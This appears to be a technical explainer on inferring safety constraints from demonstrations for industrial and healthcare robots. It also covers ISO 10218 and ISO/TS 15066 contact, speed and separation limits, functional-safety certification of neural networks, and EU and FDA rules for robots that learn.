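# Safe inverse reinforcement learning for industrial and healthcare robots that work with people

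## Constraints, rewards and demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring a demonstrator's goal from recorded behaviour, so that a robot can pursue the same goal in situations the recordings don't cover. A newer branch, constraint inference, identifies what the demonstrator takes care never to do. Suppose a robot arm's program rewards it for passing a wrench to a worker quickly, and the shortest path from the tool rack to the worker's hand runs past the worker's face. A human colleague would swing the wrench low and wide without thinking about it. Nobody has written that rule down, and Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) point out in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* that it can be impractical for a user to program every constraint a robot should obey across its tasks. But the colleague's handovers contain evidence of the rule. Each one is a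 demonstration, a recorded run of a task that the robot's designers treat as an example of acceptable behaviour.

### The decision problem, with and without a limit

Engineers usually model such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). For the wrench, a state might hold the angles of the arm's joints and the positions of the worker's head and hand, and an action might be a small movement of each joint. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state from the current state and action alone, which is the "Markov" part. A reward r(s, a) scores each action in each state, for instance as minus the distance the wrench travels in that step. A policy, written π, is the rule by which the robot chooses its next action from its current state. Solving the MDP means finding the policy with the largest expected total reward:

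$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here T is the length of the task, and γ is the discount factor (0 ≤ γ < 1), which makes later rewards count for less.

Nothing in this formula mentions faces. The constrained MDP adds a cost c(s, a), which is never negative, and a bound ε. The robot maximises the same reward as before, but only over policies that satisfy

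$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le \varepsilon$$

The choice of ε determines whether the constraint is hard or soft. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call a constraint hard when ε equals the lowest cost that any run of the task can have, which researchers commonly set at zero. With any larger ε the constraint is soft, and some runs may exceed the bound as long as the average stays within it. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, define a hard constraint directly as a limit that must hold with probability 1 at every step. The two definitions agree at ε = 0, because non-negative costs average to zero only if all of them are zero.

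Suppose a handover has a cost of 1 if the wrench enters a zone around the worker's face and 0 otherwise, and ignore discounting. With ε = 0 the wrench never enters the zone, while with ε = 0.01 it may do so in one handover in a hundred. The average cost also doesn't show how harm is spread. If a graze has a cost of 1 and a serious injury has a cost of 100, a graze in every hundredth handover and a serious injury in every ten-thousandth both average 0.01, so a bound that allows one also allows the other.

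Soft constraints can also make a robot behave randomly, which is poorly suited to work near people. Suppose the direct path is worth 1 more than the wide one, and the bound allows the direct path in 1% of handovers. The best policy then takes the direct path in the full 1% of handovers, chosen at random. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) works through a similar two-state example, in which randomised policies earn more than any permitted deterministic policy. It also observes that randomised behaviour is hard to defend in engineering because it raises questions of accountability and explanation.

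A hard constraint may be impossible for any policy to meet. If the worker can lean into the arm's path at any moment, the chance of entering the prohibited zone is never exactly zero. An engineer then has to restate the limit as something the robot can control, such as its speed near the worker's head.

### Why a large enough gain outweighs a penalty

Liu and colleagues use a simple numerical example to show what goes wrong when a penalty replaces a constraint. In a version adapted to the wrench, the path past the face earns 10 points and the path around it earns 9, and the demonstrator always goes around. A learner can explain this by marking the zone near the face as forbidden, or by subtracting a penalty slightly larger than 1 for passing the face, say 1.5, which lowers the direct path's score to 8.5. Both explanations produce identical behaviour in the workshop where the demonstrations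 took place.

Now someone parks a trolley beside the bench, and the path around the face becomes longer and earns only 8.

| | Path past the face | Path around | Choice with a penalty of 1.5 | Choice with a hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original workshop | 10 | 9 | around (9 against 8.5) | around |
| Trolley in the way | 10 | 8 | past the face (8.5 against 8) | around |

Because of the trolley, the path past the person's face has the highest total reward even after the penalty. A hard constraint rules out that path, however high its reward.

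A larger penalty of 5 would still work with the trolley there, but it would fail as soon as the detour lost more than 5 points. A learned penalty has a more basic problem, because the demonstrations show only that the colleague gave up 1 point to avoid the face. They would look the same if she had been willing to give up 2 points or 2,000, so the data give the learner no reason to choose a large penalty over a small one.

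Designers who set penalties by hand face a related problem in choosing the weights. According to *CSPO* (2026), a paper on training policies under constraints, a smooth penalty on violations typically matches the constrained problem exactly only as its weight goes to infinity. Certain non-smooth penalties can match it with finite weights under extra conditions. Large weights can make training noisy and the resulting behaviour overcautious.

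In some problems, no fixed penalty weight gives the right solution. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, with ε between 0 and 1. The solution is the point where sin x equals ε. If we replace the constraint with a weighted term c·sin x added to the objective, any weight below 1 puts the minimum at x = π/2, which violates the constraint. Any weight above 1 puts it at x = 0, which satisfies the constraint but makes cos x larger than necessary.

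Their argument about accountability probably matters more for machines that work beside people. A constraint sets a level, and an inspector can check whether the machine meets it. A penalty weight gives the inspector no level to check, so an engineer who lowers the weight relaxes the requirement while appearing only to tune the software. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for mere preferences, such as smooth motion over jerky motion. They also concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve and that a limit met on training data may not hold on new data.

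### What each inverse method takes as known

So far, a designer has specified the reward and the limit. Inverse methods infer one or both from demonstrations, and they differ in what they take as given.

| Method | Taken as known, besides demonstrations | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | A simulator or samples of how actions change the state | Reward |
| Inverse optimal control | Equations of motion, and usually the general form of the cost | Cost to be minimised (a reward with its sign reversed) |
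| Constraint inference | The reward, and a simulator or a model of motion | Constraint |
| Constrained IRL | The constraint | Reward |

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell define inverse reinforcement learning as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. This reward function is rarely unique. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed because several rewards can lead to the same best policy.

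Inverse optimal control is the control-engineering counterpart of IRL. Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025) present a typical version in *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*. They assume that the transition probabilities are known and that the cost is a weighted sum of known features, and they recover the weights. For a handover, the features might be distance, effort and jerk. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Marketing* (2017) distinguishes the two fields by whether the dynamics are assumed to be known, as in inverse optimal control, or available only through samples, as in IRL. But usage varies, and Wang and colleagues treat the two names as synonyms, so readers have to check what information a method was given, whichever name it uses.

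Constraint inference, also called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, finds the constraints given the objective. Chou and colleagues call it complementary to IRL, which finds the objective given the constraints. Constraint inference relies on a known reward. If short paths are better and a competent colleague repeatedly takes a long one, the shorter paths she could have taken must break some rule. Without a known reward, the detour is ambiguous, since she may swing the wrench low to avoid the worker's face or because it is easier on her shoulder. A later section describes the algorithm that turns this inference into a map of forbidden states.

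That is a strong assumption. Path length may be a fair guess at what people minimise in a tool handover, but it is much less clear what a nurse minimises while turning a patient. An error in the assumed reward can directly cause an error in the inferred constraint.

Control engineers have their own form of constraint inference, called constrained inverse optimal control, which Zhang and colleagues describe. It relies on the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a set of equations that a best path under constraints must satisfy. If the limit is written as c ≤ 0, it has a multiplier λ ≥ 0 at each moment, which measures roughly how much the path could improve if the limit were loosened slightly. The product λc must be zero, so λ can be positive only where c is zero, such as where the wrench skims the edge of the zone around the head. When the wrench is well clear of the zone, c is negative and λ must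 be zero, so the limit has no influence on that part of the path. The learner searches for the constraint that brings the recorded paths closest to satisfying all the equations. The method needs few demonstrations, but it normally requires known equations of motion and a constraint of known shape, such as a sphere of unknown radius.

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning removes both requirements but usually relies on trial and error. The learner proposes a constraint, trains a policy under it, compares the result with the demonstrations and tries again. Zhang and colleagues note that the trial policies may break the true constraint, which rules out running them on a real arm with a person in reach. Even methods that learn from a fixed dataset have often needed some recordings of unsafe behaviour. Zhang and colleagues propose learning a model of motion from safe demonstrations and using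 it to generate higher-reward paths that the demonstrator chose not to take. These paths serve as the unsafe examples, so nobody has to record unsafe behaviour. They have tested the method only in simulation.

Some researchers doubt that constraint inference needs specialized methods. In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen and colleagues (2024) used a simplified procedure that matched or beat earlier methods on a set of simulated control benchmarks. *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, an account of the same work, describes the procedure as a reduction to ordinary IRL that is equivalent for a broad class of constraints. Liu and colleagues agree that learning a single corrected reward makes training more stable, but they object that a correction learned as part of the reward may stop protecting people once the rewards change. They also argue that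 turning the correction back into a constraint requires finding the right multiplier, which is as hard as solving the original constrained problem. The simplification therefore seems a good choice where the robot will work under the conditions of its demonstrations, but a worse one where the layout or the task will change.

### Learned rewards, learned constraints and preset constraints

Liu and colleagues point out that "constrained IRL", in the last row of the table above, uses predefined constraints rather than inferring them. The name makes it easy to confuse with constraint inference. The same confusion can arise with whole robot systems, so it helps to check where each system's limits came from.

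A robot that learns a reward from a colleague's handovers might learn that people like to receive a tool handle first and at waist height. It will usually keep away from the person's face because waist height earns a high reward, but no constraint stops it from approaching the face if another term in the reward grows large enough.

A robot may learn a constraint by assuming a reward for short paths and inferring, from detours in the demonstrations, that the region around a person's head is off limits. Only a robot that learns constraints in this way finds a limit that nobody wrote down. That limit is no more reliable than the demonstrations and the assumed reward.

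A robot may instead follow a constraint that an engineer set by hand, such as a minimum distance of 30 centimetres from any detected head. Engineers often put such limits in a safety filter, which checks each action a policy outputs and alters or blocks unsafe ones. The filter works the same way whether the policy was learned from demonstrations or written by a programmer, so a good safety record for the whole system is little evidence of what the robot learned.

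Real systems mix these, most often by learning a reward within a preset limit. Scobee's dissertation, *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, covers learning both rewards and constraints. One part uses IRL to create haptic feedback, forces that a person feels while sharing control of a machine with a computer. Another adapts IRL to infer hard constraints from demonstrations when the task reward is given. Scobee's reason is that optimising reward alone can miss hard safety requirements.

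### Factories and clinics

The same methods can serve industrial and healthcare robots because both work within arm's reach of people, often touching the same object or the person's body, and a mistake can injure someone. In both settings, the right limit also depends on the person. An arm height that is safe near a short worker can be level with a tall worker's face, and a shoulder recovering from surgery can't move as far as a healthy one. The MDP's state therefore has to include facts about the person, or the robot will apply one person's limit to another. Soft constraints are also risky when people differ, because they bound only the expected cost. That cost is an average over everyone the robot meets, so a robot can stay within the bound while one unusual patient bears nearly all of the harm.

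Industrial and healthcare settings differ in how well a person can respond to a robot's error. An assembly worker is normally a trained adult who knows the machine, can see it coming and can step back or press a stop button. A patient may be lying down, sedated, paralysed or confused, with an arm already in the robot's grip. A badly placed path that would be a near miss for a worker who steps back can therefore end in contact with a patient. How much force that contact may carry is a matter for safety standards.

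The two settings also tend to differ in who gives the demonstrations. A worker who shows a robot how to hand over a wrench may well be the person who later receives it, and she can object if the robot gets it wrong. In a clinic, the demonstrator is typically a therapist or a surgeon, and the limit protects the patient. When a therapist eases off because a patient winces, the robot's sensors may not register the pain. The recording then includes the easing off but not its cause, and a learner that has only joint angles may infer a limit on the angle instead of on the patient's pain.

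## What safety rules demand of robots near workers and patients

A company that puts a robot arm beside a worker has to follow safety limits that standards bodies publish, not just those the robot learns from demonstrations. The published limits cover force, pressure and distance, and include a maximum failure rate for the protective parts. A robot may infer further limits from how a worker hands over objects, but these can only tighten the published ones. The main standard for factories is ISO 10218, a two-part document from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Part 1 covers the robot as its maker supplies it, and Part 2 covers the finished application, including the gripper, the workpiece and the program.

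### What changed in 2025

ISO replaced the 2011 editions of both parts in February 2025. The main changes to Part 2 include requirements for collaborative applications, clearer functional safety rules and some cybersecurity rules (ISO, 2025). Functional safety is the portion of a machine's safety that depends on its control system working correctly, for instance on a stop signal reaching the motors.

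The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot" because engineers can design and validate only an application as collaborative, not a robot on its own. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, link the change to the danger that people who think such robots are safe by design may neglect the controls. The same arm can be harmless with a sponge in its gripper and dangerous with a screwdriver. ISO's definition of a robot application includes the task program, so a policy learned from new demonstrations changes the application even when the hardware stays the same.

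Much of the new material comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification of 2016 on robots that share a workspace with people. It described four ways of working together:

- In a monitored stop, the robot stands still under the watch of its safety system while a person is close.
- In hand guiding, the person moves the arm.
- In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops as a person approaches, so that it never touches them while moving.
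- In power and force limiting, contact may happen but has to stay below set limits.

Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025) note in *New standards for industrial robots* that the 2025 edition no longer treats the monitored stop as a collaborative capability but keeps the other three.

According to Zanella and colleagues, the contact limits moved unchanged into Annex M of Part 2. ISO labels that annex informative, whereas Annex L, which contains the separation-distance calculation, is normative, so anyone who claims to meet the standard must follow it. The firm that builds the application still can't ignore the contact limits, because Part 2 has a separate clause on verifying them. The new edition also absorbs earlier guidance on grippers and on stations where people load parts by hand, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

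The standard has legal weight in Europe. *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article from IBF Solutions, a supplier of software for CE marking, reports that the EU published references to both parts in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026. If a manufacturer follows them, its machine is now presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Machinery Directive. A manufacturer that departs from them has to show safety in some other way.

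### How hard a robot may touch someone

The contact limits depend on whether the contact is quasi-static or transient. In quasi-static contact, the robot traps a body part against something, as when its arm presses a worker's hand onto a bench. In transient contact, the robot bumps a body part that is free to recoil, and the load lasts less than half a second. People tolerate brief loads better, so the transient limits are twice the quasi-static ones for most of the body.

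*Collaborative robot systems* (2017), from the German accident insurers' association (DGUV), contains the underlying table and notes that ISO/TS 15066 adopted the values. The stiffness figures below come from the same document and specify the springs in the measuring device.

| Body region | Force, trapped | Force, free impact | Peak pressure, trapped | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 190–300 N/cm² | 75 N/mm |
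| Lower arm and wrist | 160 N | 320 N | 180–190 N/cm² | 40 N/mm |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120–170 N/cm² | 25 N/mm |
| Face | 65 N | none given | 110 N/cm² | 75 N/mm |

An application fails if any contact exceeds either the force limit or the pressure limit. A padded gripper spreads its load, so it usually reaches the force limit first, while the edge of a wrench often reaches the pressure limit first.

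The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed a probe against 100 healthy adults and recorded when pressure began to turn into pain. DGUV states that the published values correspond to the third quartile of the results. If that term has its usual meaning, about three-quarters of the measured pain thresholds lay at or below the limit, so a contact at the limit would hurt many people slightly. The force limits come from a review of 180 sources and mark loads that should cause less than a minor injury. Zanella and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066 describes its own data as limited and open to revision.

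### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot can't control directly how hard it will hit a hand, but it can control how fast it moves. ISO/TS 15066 links the two with a simple model, in which the robot and the body part are two masses and the flesh between them is a spring of stiffness k. Let the robot have effective mass m_R and approach at speed v, and let the hand have effective mass m_H and be at rest. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, which by conservation of momentum is v·m_R/(m_R + m_H). At that instant the force on the hand reaches its peak, F = kx, where x is the compression. The kinetic energy that the two masses have lost by then sits in the spring:

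$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mu v^{2}=\frac{F^{2}}{2k},\qquad \mu=\frac{m_R\,m_H}{m_R+m_H}$$

The quantity μ is the reduced mass of the pair. Solving for the speed gives

$$v_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

The technical specification derived this formula by assuming a collision with no rebound. Zanella and colleagues show that the assumption is unnecessary because any rebound comes after the force peaks.

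If a robot with an effective mass of 12 kg passes a wrench to a worker whose hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kg, their reduced mass μ is 12 × 0.6 / 12.6, or about 0.571 kg. With a stiffness k of 75 N/mm (75,000 N/m), √(μk) is about 207 kg/s. The transient limit of 280 N therefore permits a maximum speed of 280/207, or about 1.35 m/s. In a collision at that speed, the flesh compresses by 3.7 mm and absorbs about half a joule.

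Zanella and colleagues argue that an engineer should treat a hand that can't recoil as infinitely heavy, which makes μ equal to the robot's full 12 kg. The permitted speed then drops to 0.30 m/s with the same 280 N. They note that ISO/TS 15066 adjusts only the force limit for this case, not the speed formula. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) applies the immobile-hand version of the formula to two commercial arms and gets similar speeds, 0.26 m/s for a UR10e and 0.32 m/s for a KUKA iiwa.

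A sharp tool also lowers the force limit, because it concentrates the force on a small area. The pressure limit for the back of the worker's non-dominant hand is 190 N/cm², doubled to 380 N/cm² for a brief impact. If the wrench hits there with an edge of 0.25 cm², the force can be at most 95 N.

| Contact with the 12 kg robot | Force limit | Reduced mass | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free hand, blunt surface | 280 N | 0.571 kg | 1.35 m/s |
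| Free hand, 0.25 cm² edge | 95 N | 0.571 kg | 0.46 m/s |
| Hand against the bench, first half-second | 280 N | 12 kg | 0.30 m/s |
| Hand against the bench, using the lasting limit | 140 N | 12 kg | 0.15 m/s |

Zanella and colleagues observe that the permitted speed is proportional to the contact area. If the force limit also applies, as DGUV requires, this holds on this part of the hand only up to about 0.74 cm², above which the 280 N force limit restricts the speed.

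For the face, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists a force limit of 65 N, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and an effective mass of 4.4 kg. Putting these into the formula with the 12 kg robot gives 0.13 m/s, but this doesn't make touching a face at that speed acceptable. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) interprets ISO/TS 15066 as forbidding any contact with the head that carries energy. DGUV is slightly less strict. It tells designers to exclude head contact through the layout, to minimise and measure any that they can't fully exclude, and never to let the robot touch sensitive areas such as the eyes or larynx. The colleague who swings the wrench low and wide is therefore following a rule that the standards already contain in a general form. Her demonstrations can add information about how much room people like to have beyond what the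 rule requires.

The robot's own mass is the least certain input. ISO/TS 15066 allows engineers to take half the mass of the moving parts plus the payload, so 12 kg could describe an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load. In reality, the mass that a person feels depends on the arm's pose and on the direction of the blow. For a direction u and joint positions q, Zanella and colleagues give the more exact value

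$$m_u(q)=\left(u^{\top}J(q)\,M(q)^{-1}J(q)^{\top}u\right)^{-1}$$

where M is the matrix of the arm's inertia and J converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. The simple rule often overstates the mass and slows the robot needlessly, but in some poses it understates the mass and permits a speed that is too high. The error matters most for a trapped hand. If the effective mass rises from 12 to 17 kg, the limit for a free hand barely moves, from 1.35 to 1.34 m/s, while the limit for a trapped hand falls from 0.30 to 0.25 m/s.

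### How far away a robot has to stay

An arm that moves faster than the contact limits allow needs to slow down or stop before anyone reaches it. The protective separation distance is the smallest gap at which it can still do so. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, give the formula as

$$S_p=S_h+S_r+S_s+C+Z_d+Z_r$$

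Consider an arm that moves towards a worker at 1.0 m/s. Its sensors and controller take 0.1 s to react, and it then brakes evenly to a halt in 0.3 s. If no sensor measures the worker's speed, Bricher and Müller use a worker speed of 1.6 m/s for gaps above half a metre and 2.0 m/s for smaller gaps.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the worker walks before the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
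| S_r | How far the robot moves before it starts braking | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | 1.0 × 0.3 / 2 | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a hand can reach in before detection | chosen | 0.10 m |
| Z_d | Error in the worker's measured position | chosen | 0.05 m |
| Z_r | Error in the robot's position | negligible | 0.00 m |
| S_p | Total | | 1.04 m |

*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* combines the first three terms into one expression based on the two speeds, which gives the same 0.89 m. It also supports leaving out the robot's position error, which is typically about a tenth of a millimetre.

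More than half of the required gap comes from the worker's walking, so reaction time matters more than the robot's speed alone would suggest. With the worker walking at 1.6 m/s and the robot moving at 1.0 m/s, a vision system that takes 0.3 s instead of 0.1 s adds 0.2 × (1.6 + 1.0), or 0.52 m. Slowing the robot reduces the gap because the robot covers less ground and needs less time to stop. At 0.5 m/s with a braking time of 0.15 s, the required gap shrinks to about 0.64 m.

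A robot can't hand over an object while keeping its distance from a person, so handover systems usually need both separation monitoring and contact limits. In *Safe physical HRI*, the arm slows to a permitted contact speed as a person approaches, but doesn't stop. For an impact to the chest, the paper assumes a pressure limit of 240 N/cm² over 1 cm², a chest mass of 40 kg and a robot mass of about 12 kg. These values give a speed limit of 0.50 m/s, but the paper uses a more cautious 0.42 m/s. The arm has to begin slowing from full speed when the person is 0.73 m away. Bricher and Müller combine the methods in the same way and leave out the braking term S_s, because their robot isn't supposed to stop.

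Separation monitoring and constraint inference address different errors. A robot might use a learned constraint to choose an acceptable route past a seated worker. The separation distance is set on the assumption that she may walk straight towards the arm at any moment, whatever she did in the demonstrations.

### Why a neural network is hard to certify

A speed limit doesn't protect people if the circuit that enforces it fails, so standards treat a monitored stop or a monitored speed as a safety function and grade its reliability. ISO 13849-1 uses performance levels from a (lowest) to e (highest). IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels (SIL), where a higher number means greater reliability. Both grades depend partly on how likely a dangerous failure is in an hour of operation.

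Under the 2011 edition, robot safety functions generally needed performance level d with a "category 3" design, in which no single fault disables the protection. Ferraro and colleagues explain that the 2025 edition lets a manufacturer instead show level d or SIL 2 with fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 258 years of continuous operation. IBF Solutions adds that Part 2 now lists a default level for each function. A protective stop, which the machine triggers itself, needs level d, as does the function that holds the arm at a reduced speed of at most 250 mm/s. An emergency stop, which a person triggers by pressing a button, needs only level c.

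Part 1 relaxes the requirement for very weak robots. A Class I robot has at most 10 kg of moving mass, can't exceed 250 mm/s and can't press with more than 50 N. If the manufacturer shows that the robot physically can't exceed these limits, even without software to enforce them, its safety functions need only level b. The arm of such a robot can do little harm under a badly learned policy, but a hot or sharp tool could still do a lot. Ferraro and colleagues therefore stress that high-risk applications need a higher level even with a Class I robot.

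One obstacle to using a neural network as a safety function, for instance to recognise a worker's head in a camera image and trigger a stop, is the amount of evidence required. With testing alone, showing a failure rate below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour with 95% confidence would take about 6.8 million hours without a dangerous failure. Retraining the network changes the system being tested, so much of that evidence would no longer apply.

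Conventional safety engineering avoids such tests by analyzing how individual parts fail. An engineer knows how often a relay sticks and what happens when it does, and can add a second relay as a backup. But a neural network can miss a worker in an unfamiliar reflective jacket without any part being broken. It will miss her every time, and so will a second copy of the same network. The engineer also cannot find the gap by reading the network's weights, as he could with a short program that stops the robot.

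Timing is another difficulty because, as Bricher and Müller explain, functional safety standards require the worst-case reaction time, including the effects of hardware faults and communication delays. They built a system that uses deep learning to locate individual body parts and adjusts a robot's speed based on their positions, which cut the time for a screwing task by up to 15%. They estimated each network's longest delay from 300 seconds of measurements, which is reasonable for comparing networks but far too little for certification. They state that theirs is not a certified or deployable safety system.

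Connecting the network to certified hardware doesn't solve the problem. Ferraro and colleagues analyze a protective stop made of two parts in series, one at level b and one at level c, whose exact failure rates are unknown. The whole function reaches level b at most. Similarly, a certified stop circuit that relies on an uncertified network to detect people is only as dependable as the network.

DGUV instructs inspectors who measure contact forces to ignore any limit on force or speed that isn't a safety function. They must either switch such limits off or assume the highest force and speed the robot could produce. However well a robot has learned to slow down near hands, that learned behavior would not count in the measurement. DGUV also lists program changes among the reasons contact loads may change over a machine's life, so a robot that keeps learning would need repeated inspection.

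The practical arrangement lets the learned policy propose movements while a conventional safety function caps their speed and force. A safety filter can serve as that safety function only if its sensors, software and actuators together reach the level the standard requires. A filter that runs on an ordinary laboratory computer may reduce accidents, but it doesn't meet that requirement.

### An average bound and a limit on every contact

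Zanella and colleagues apply the contact limits to each interaction, requiring the robot's controller to ensure that "no interaction surpasses this threshold". A soft constraint can't express this requirement because it bounds only an average. For example, a designer might limit the average force on workers' hands to 140 N. A robot that touches 999 hands with 100 N and one hand with 400 N would meet that limit, with an average of 100.3 N, but the 400 N contact would exceed even the transient limit by 120 N.

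A constraint on how often the force exceeds the limit is closer to the standard than one on average force, but it still allows some violations. If the bound is 0.001, the force may exceed the limit in one handover in a thousand. At 60 handovers an hour, that permits an excessive contact about every 17 hours, or roughly one every two shifts.

Level d of the standards tolerates some probability of failure in the protective equipment, but an engineer may not use that tolerance to justify planned contacts above the limit. The bound of 0.001 also allows 0.06 excessive contacts an hour, about 135,000 times the failure rate of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷. To match that rate, the designer would have to set the bound near 7 × 10⁻⁹ per handover, and no realistic set of demonstrations could show whether a robot met it.

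A hard constraint is the right form for a force limit, and the speed formula converts that limit into a speed the robot can control. "Never exceed 280 N on a free hand" becomes "never approach a free hand faster than 1.35 m/s", and a conventional speed monitor can enforce that whatever reward the robot has learned. The guarantee still depends on the assumptions behind the number. If the hand is resting on the bench rather than free, the robot can obey its speed limit and still injure someone.

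### Robots that treat or care for people

ISO 10218 doesn't apply to medical robots, robots for "healthcare of a person", prosthetics or machines that lift people. It assumes an industrial workplace where the people present are working adults. Whether a robot is covered depends on its use rather than the building it is in. An arm that sorts blood samples in a hospital laboratory can fall within the standard, because ISO doesn't count laboratory automation as healthcare. An arm that bends a patient's elbow in the same hospital is excluded. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* notes that designers of other robots may use the standard's safety principles.

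The contact table is harder to apply to rehabilitation robots. The Mainz volunteers were healthy adults, and the limits cover contact that is incidental to the work. A rehabilitation robot has to push on a patient to help, sometimes for minutes, and the patient may have fragile skin or no feeling in the limb. Its designers need limits based on the treatment and the patient's condition.

ISO 13482 (2014) covers personal care robots that aren't medical devices, such as a machine that fetches objects at home or helps a healthy older person stand up. IEC 80601-2-77 (2019) covers robotically assisted surgical equipment, and IEC 80601-2-78 (2019) covers medical robots that rehabilitate or assess patients or compensate for lost movement. Both IEC documents extend IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment, and use its concept of essential performance, which is whatever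 the device must keep doing, beyond basic electrical and mechanical safety, to avoid an unacceptable risk. For a surgical arm, that could include holding an instrument still inside the patient. Stopping immediately is usually the safe response in a factory, but it may be the wrong one when the arm is holding tissue away from an artery.

Medical-device law applies on top of these standards. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, (EU) 2017/745, the manufacturer must weigh risks against clinical benefits and support its claims with clinical evidence. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent "notified body" checks the manufacturer's work, and it generally has to review significant changes to an approved design. This process suits a robot whose learned policy stays fixed after approval much better than one that revises its constraints with every patient.

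The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for medical device software that manufacturers intend to retrain. Its guidance, finalised in December 2024, covers how to submit a predetermined change control plan with the application to market a device. The plan describes the intended modifications and how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new submission for each one. For example, a company might plan to retrain a rehabilitation robot's estimate of comfortable arm movement on data from new therapy sessions, with a fixed maximum angle and a set of tests that every new version must pass. If the robot learned a new kind of constraint, that change would probably fall outside the plan, because the manufacturer could not have described it in advance.

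### European law on machines that learn

The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Under the new regulation, manufacturers must involve an outside assessor when they certify safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is unclear whether this wording covers a network that its developers train once and then freeze.

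The regulation also restricts what learning may change. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may alter settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. A self-evolving control system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space. This suggests that a constraint a handover robot infers on the shop floor may make it keep further from a worker's face, but may not shorten the minimum distance that the manufacturer has set.

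The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, the high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that affect fundamental rights and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. She reports that during the negotiations the European Parliament wanted to exempt regulated products from the Act altogether and leave AI requirements to the laws for each sector.

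EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that an amendment to the EU AI Act moves machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I, so the Act's technical duties for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machines. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act. Until then, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the machinery rules. The amendment doesn't change the Medical Device Regulation, so the AI in a surgical or rehabilitation robot can still be subject to the Act's high-risk duties from August 2028.

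The amendment also narrows the meaning of "safety function". An AI system has one only if its provider intends the system to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes systems that solely serve purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation. The law might therefore treat two companies' robots differently even if both have learned the same constraint around people's faces. A company that describes the constraint as protection for workers takes on the duties that come with a safety function, while one that calls it a comfort feature may avoid them. The second company would then need some other safety function to keep the arm away from faces.

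Critics think workers lose protection in the meantime. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* argues that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent of the AI Act's duties on matters such as data governance and bias, and that voluntary standards can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee. EUROGIP replies in effect that the essential health and safety requirements still apply in full and that lawmakers aim to reorganise the duties, not remove them. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. From January 2027, manufacturers will have to keep a learning robot within the limits of its risk assessment. But until the delegated act arrives, machinery law won't contain the AI Act's specific duties on training data, which determine the limits a robot finds when it learns constraints from demonstrations.

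## Inferring forbidden states from observed paths

Limits in safety standards come from published tables, but a robot that infers a limit from handovers relies on a statistical argument about the routes people could have taken and didn't. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) gave that argument the form that much later work builds on. Scobee's dissertation explains that the motive came from an earlier method, also in the dissertation, which used a supervisor's answers about a robot's behaviour to learn what the supervisor considered safe. That method provided information about limits only when the supervisor already thought the robot was being unsafe, a problem that recordings of safe, successful work avoid.

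### Why an unused shortcut is evidence

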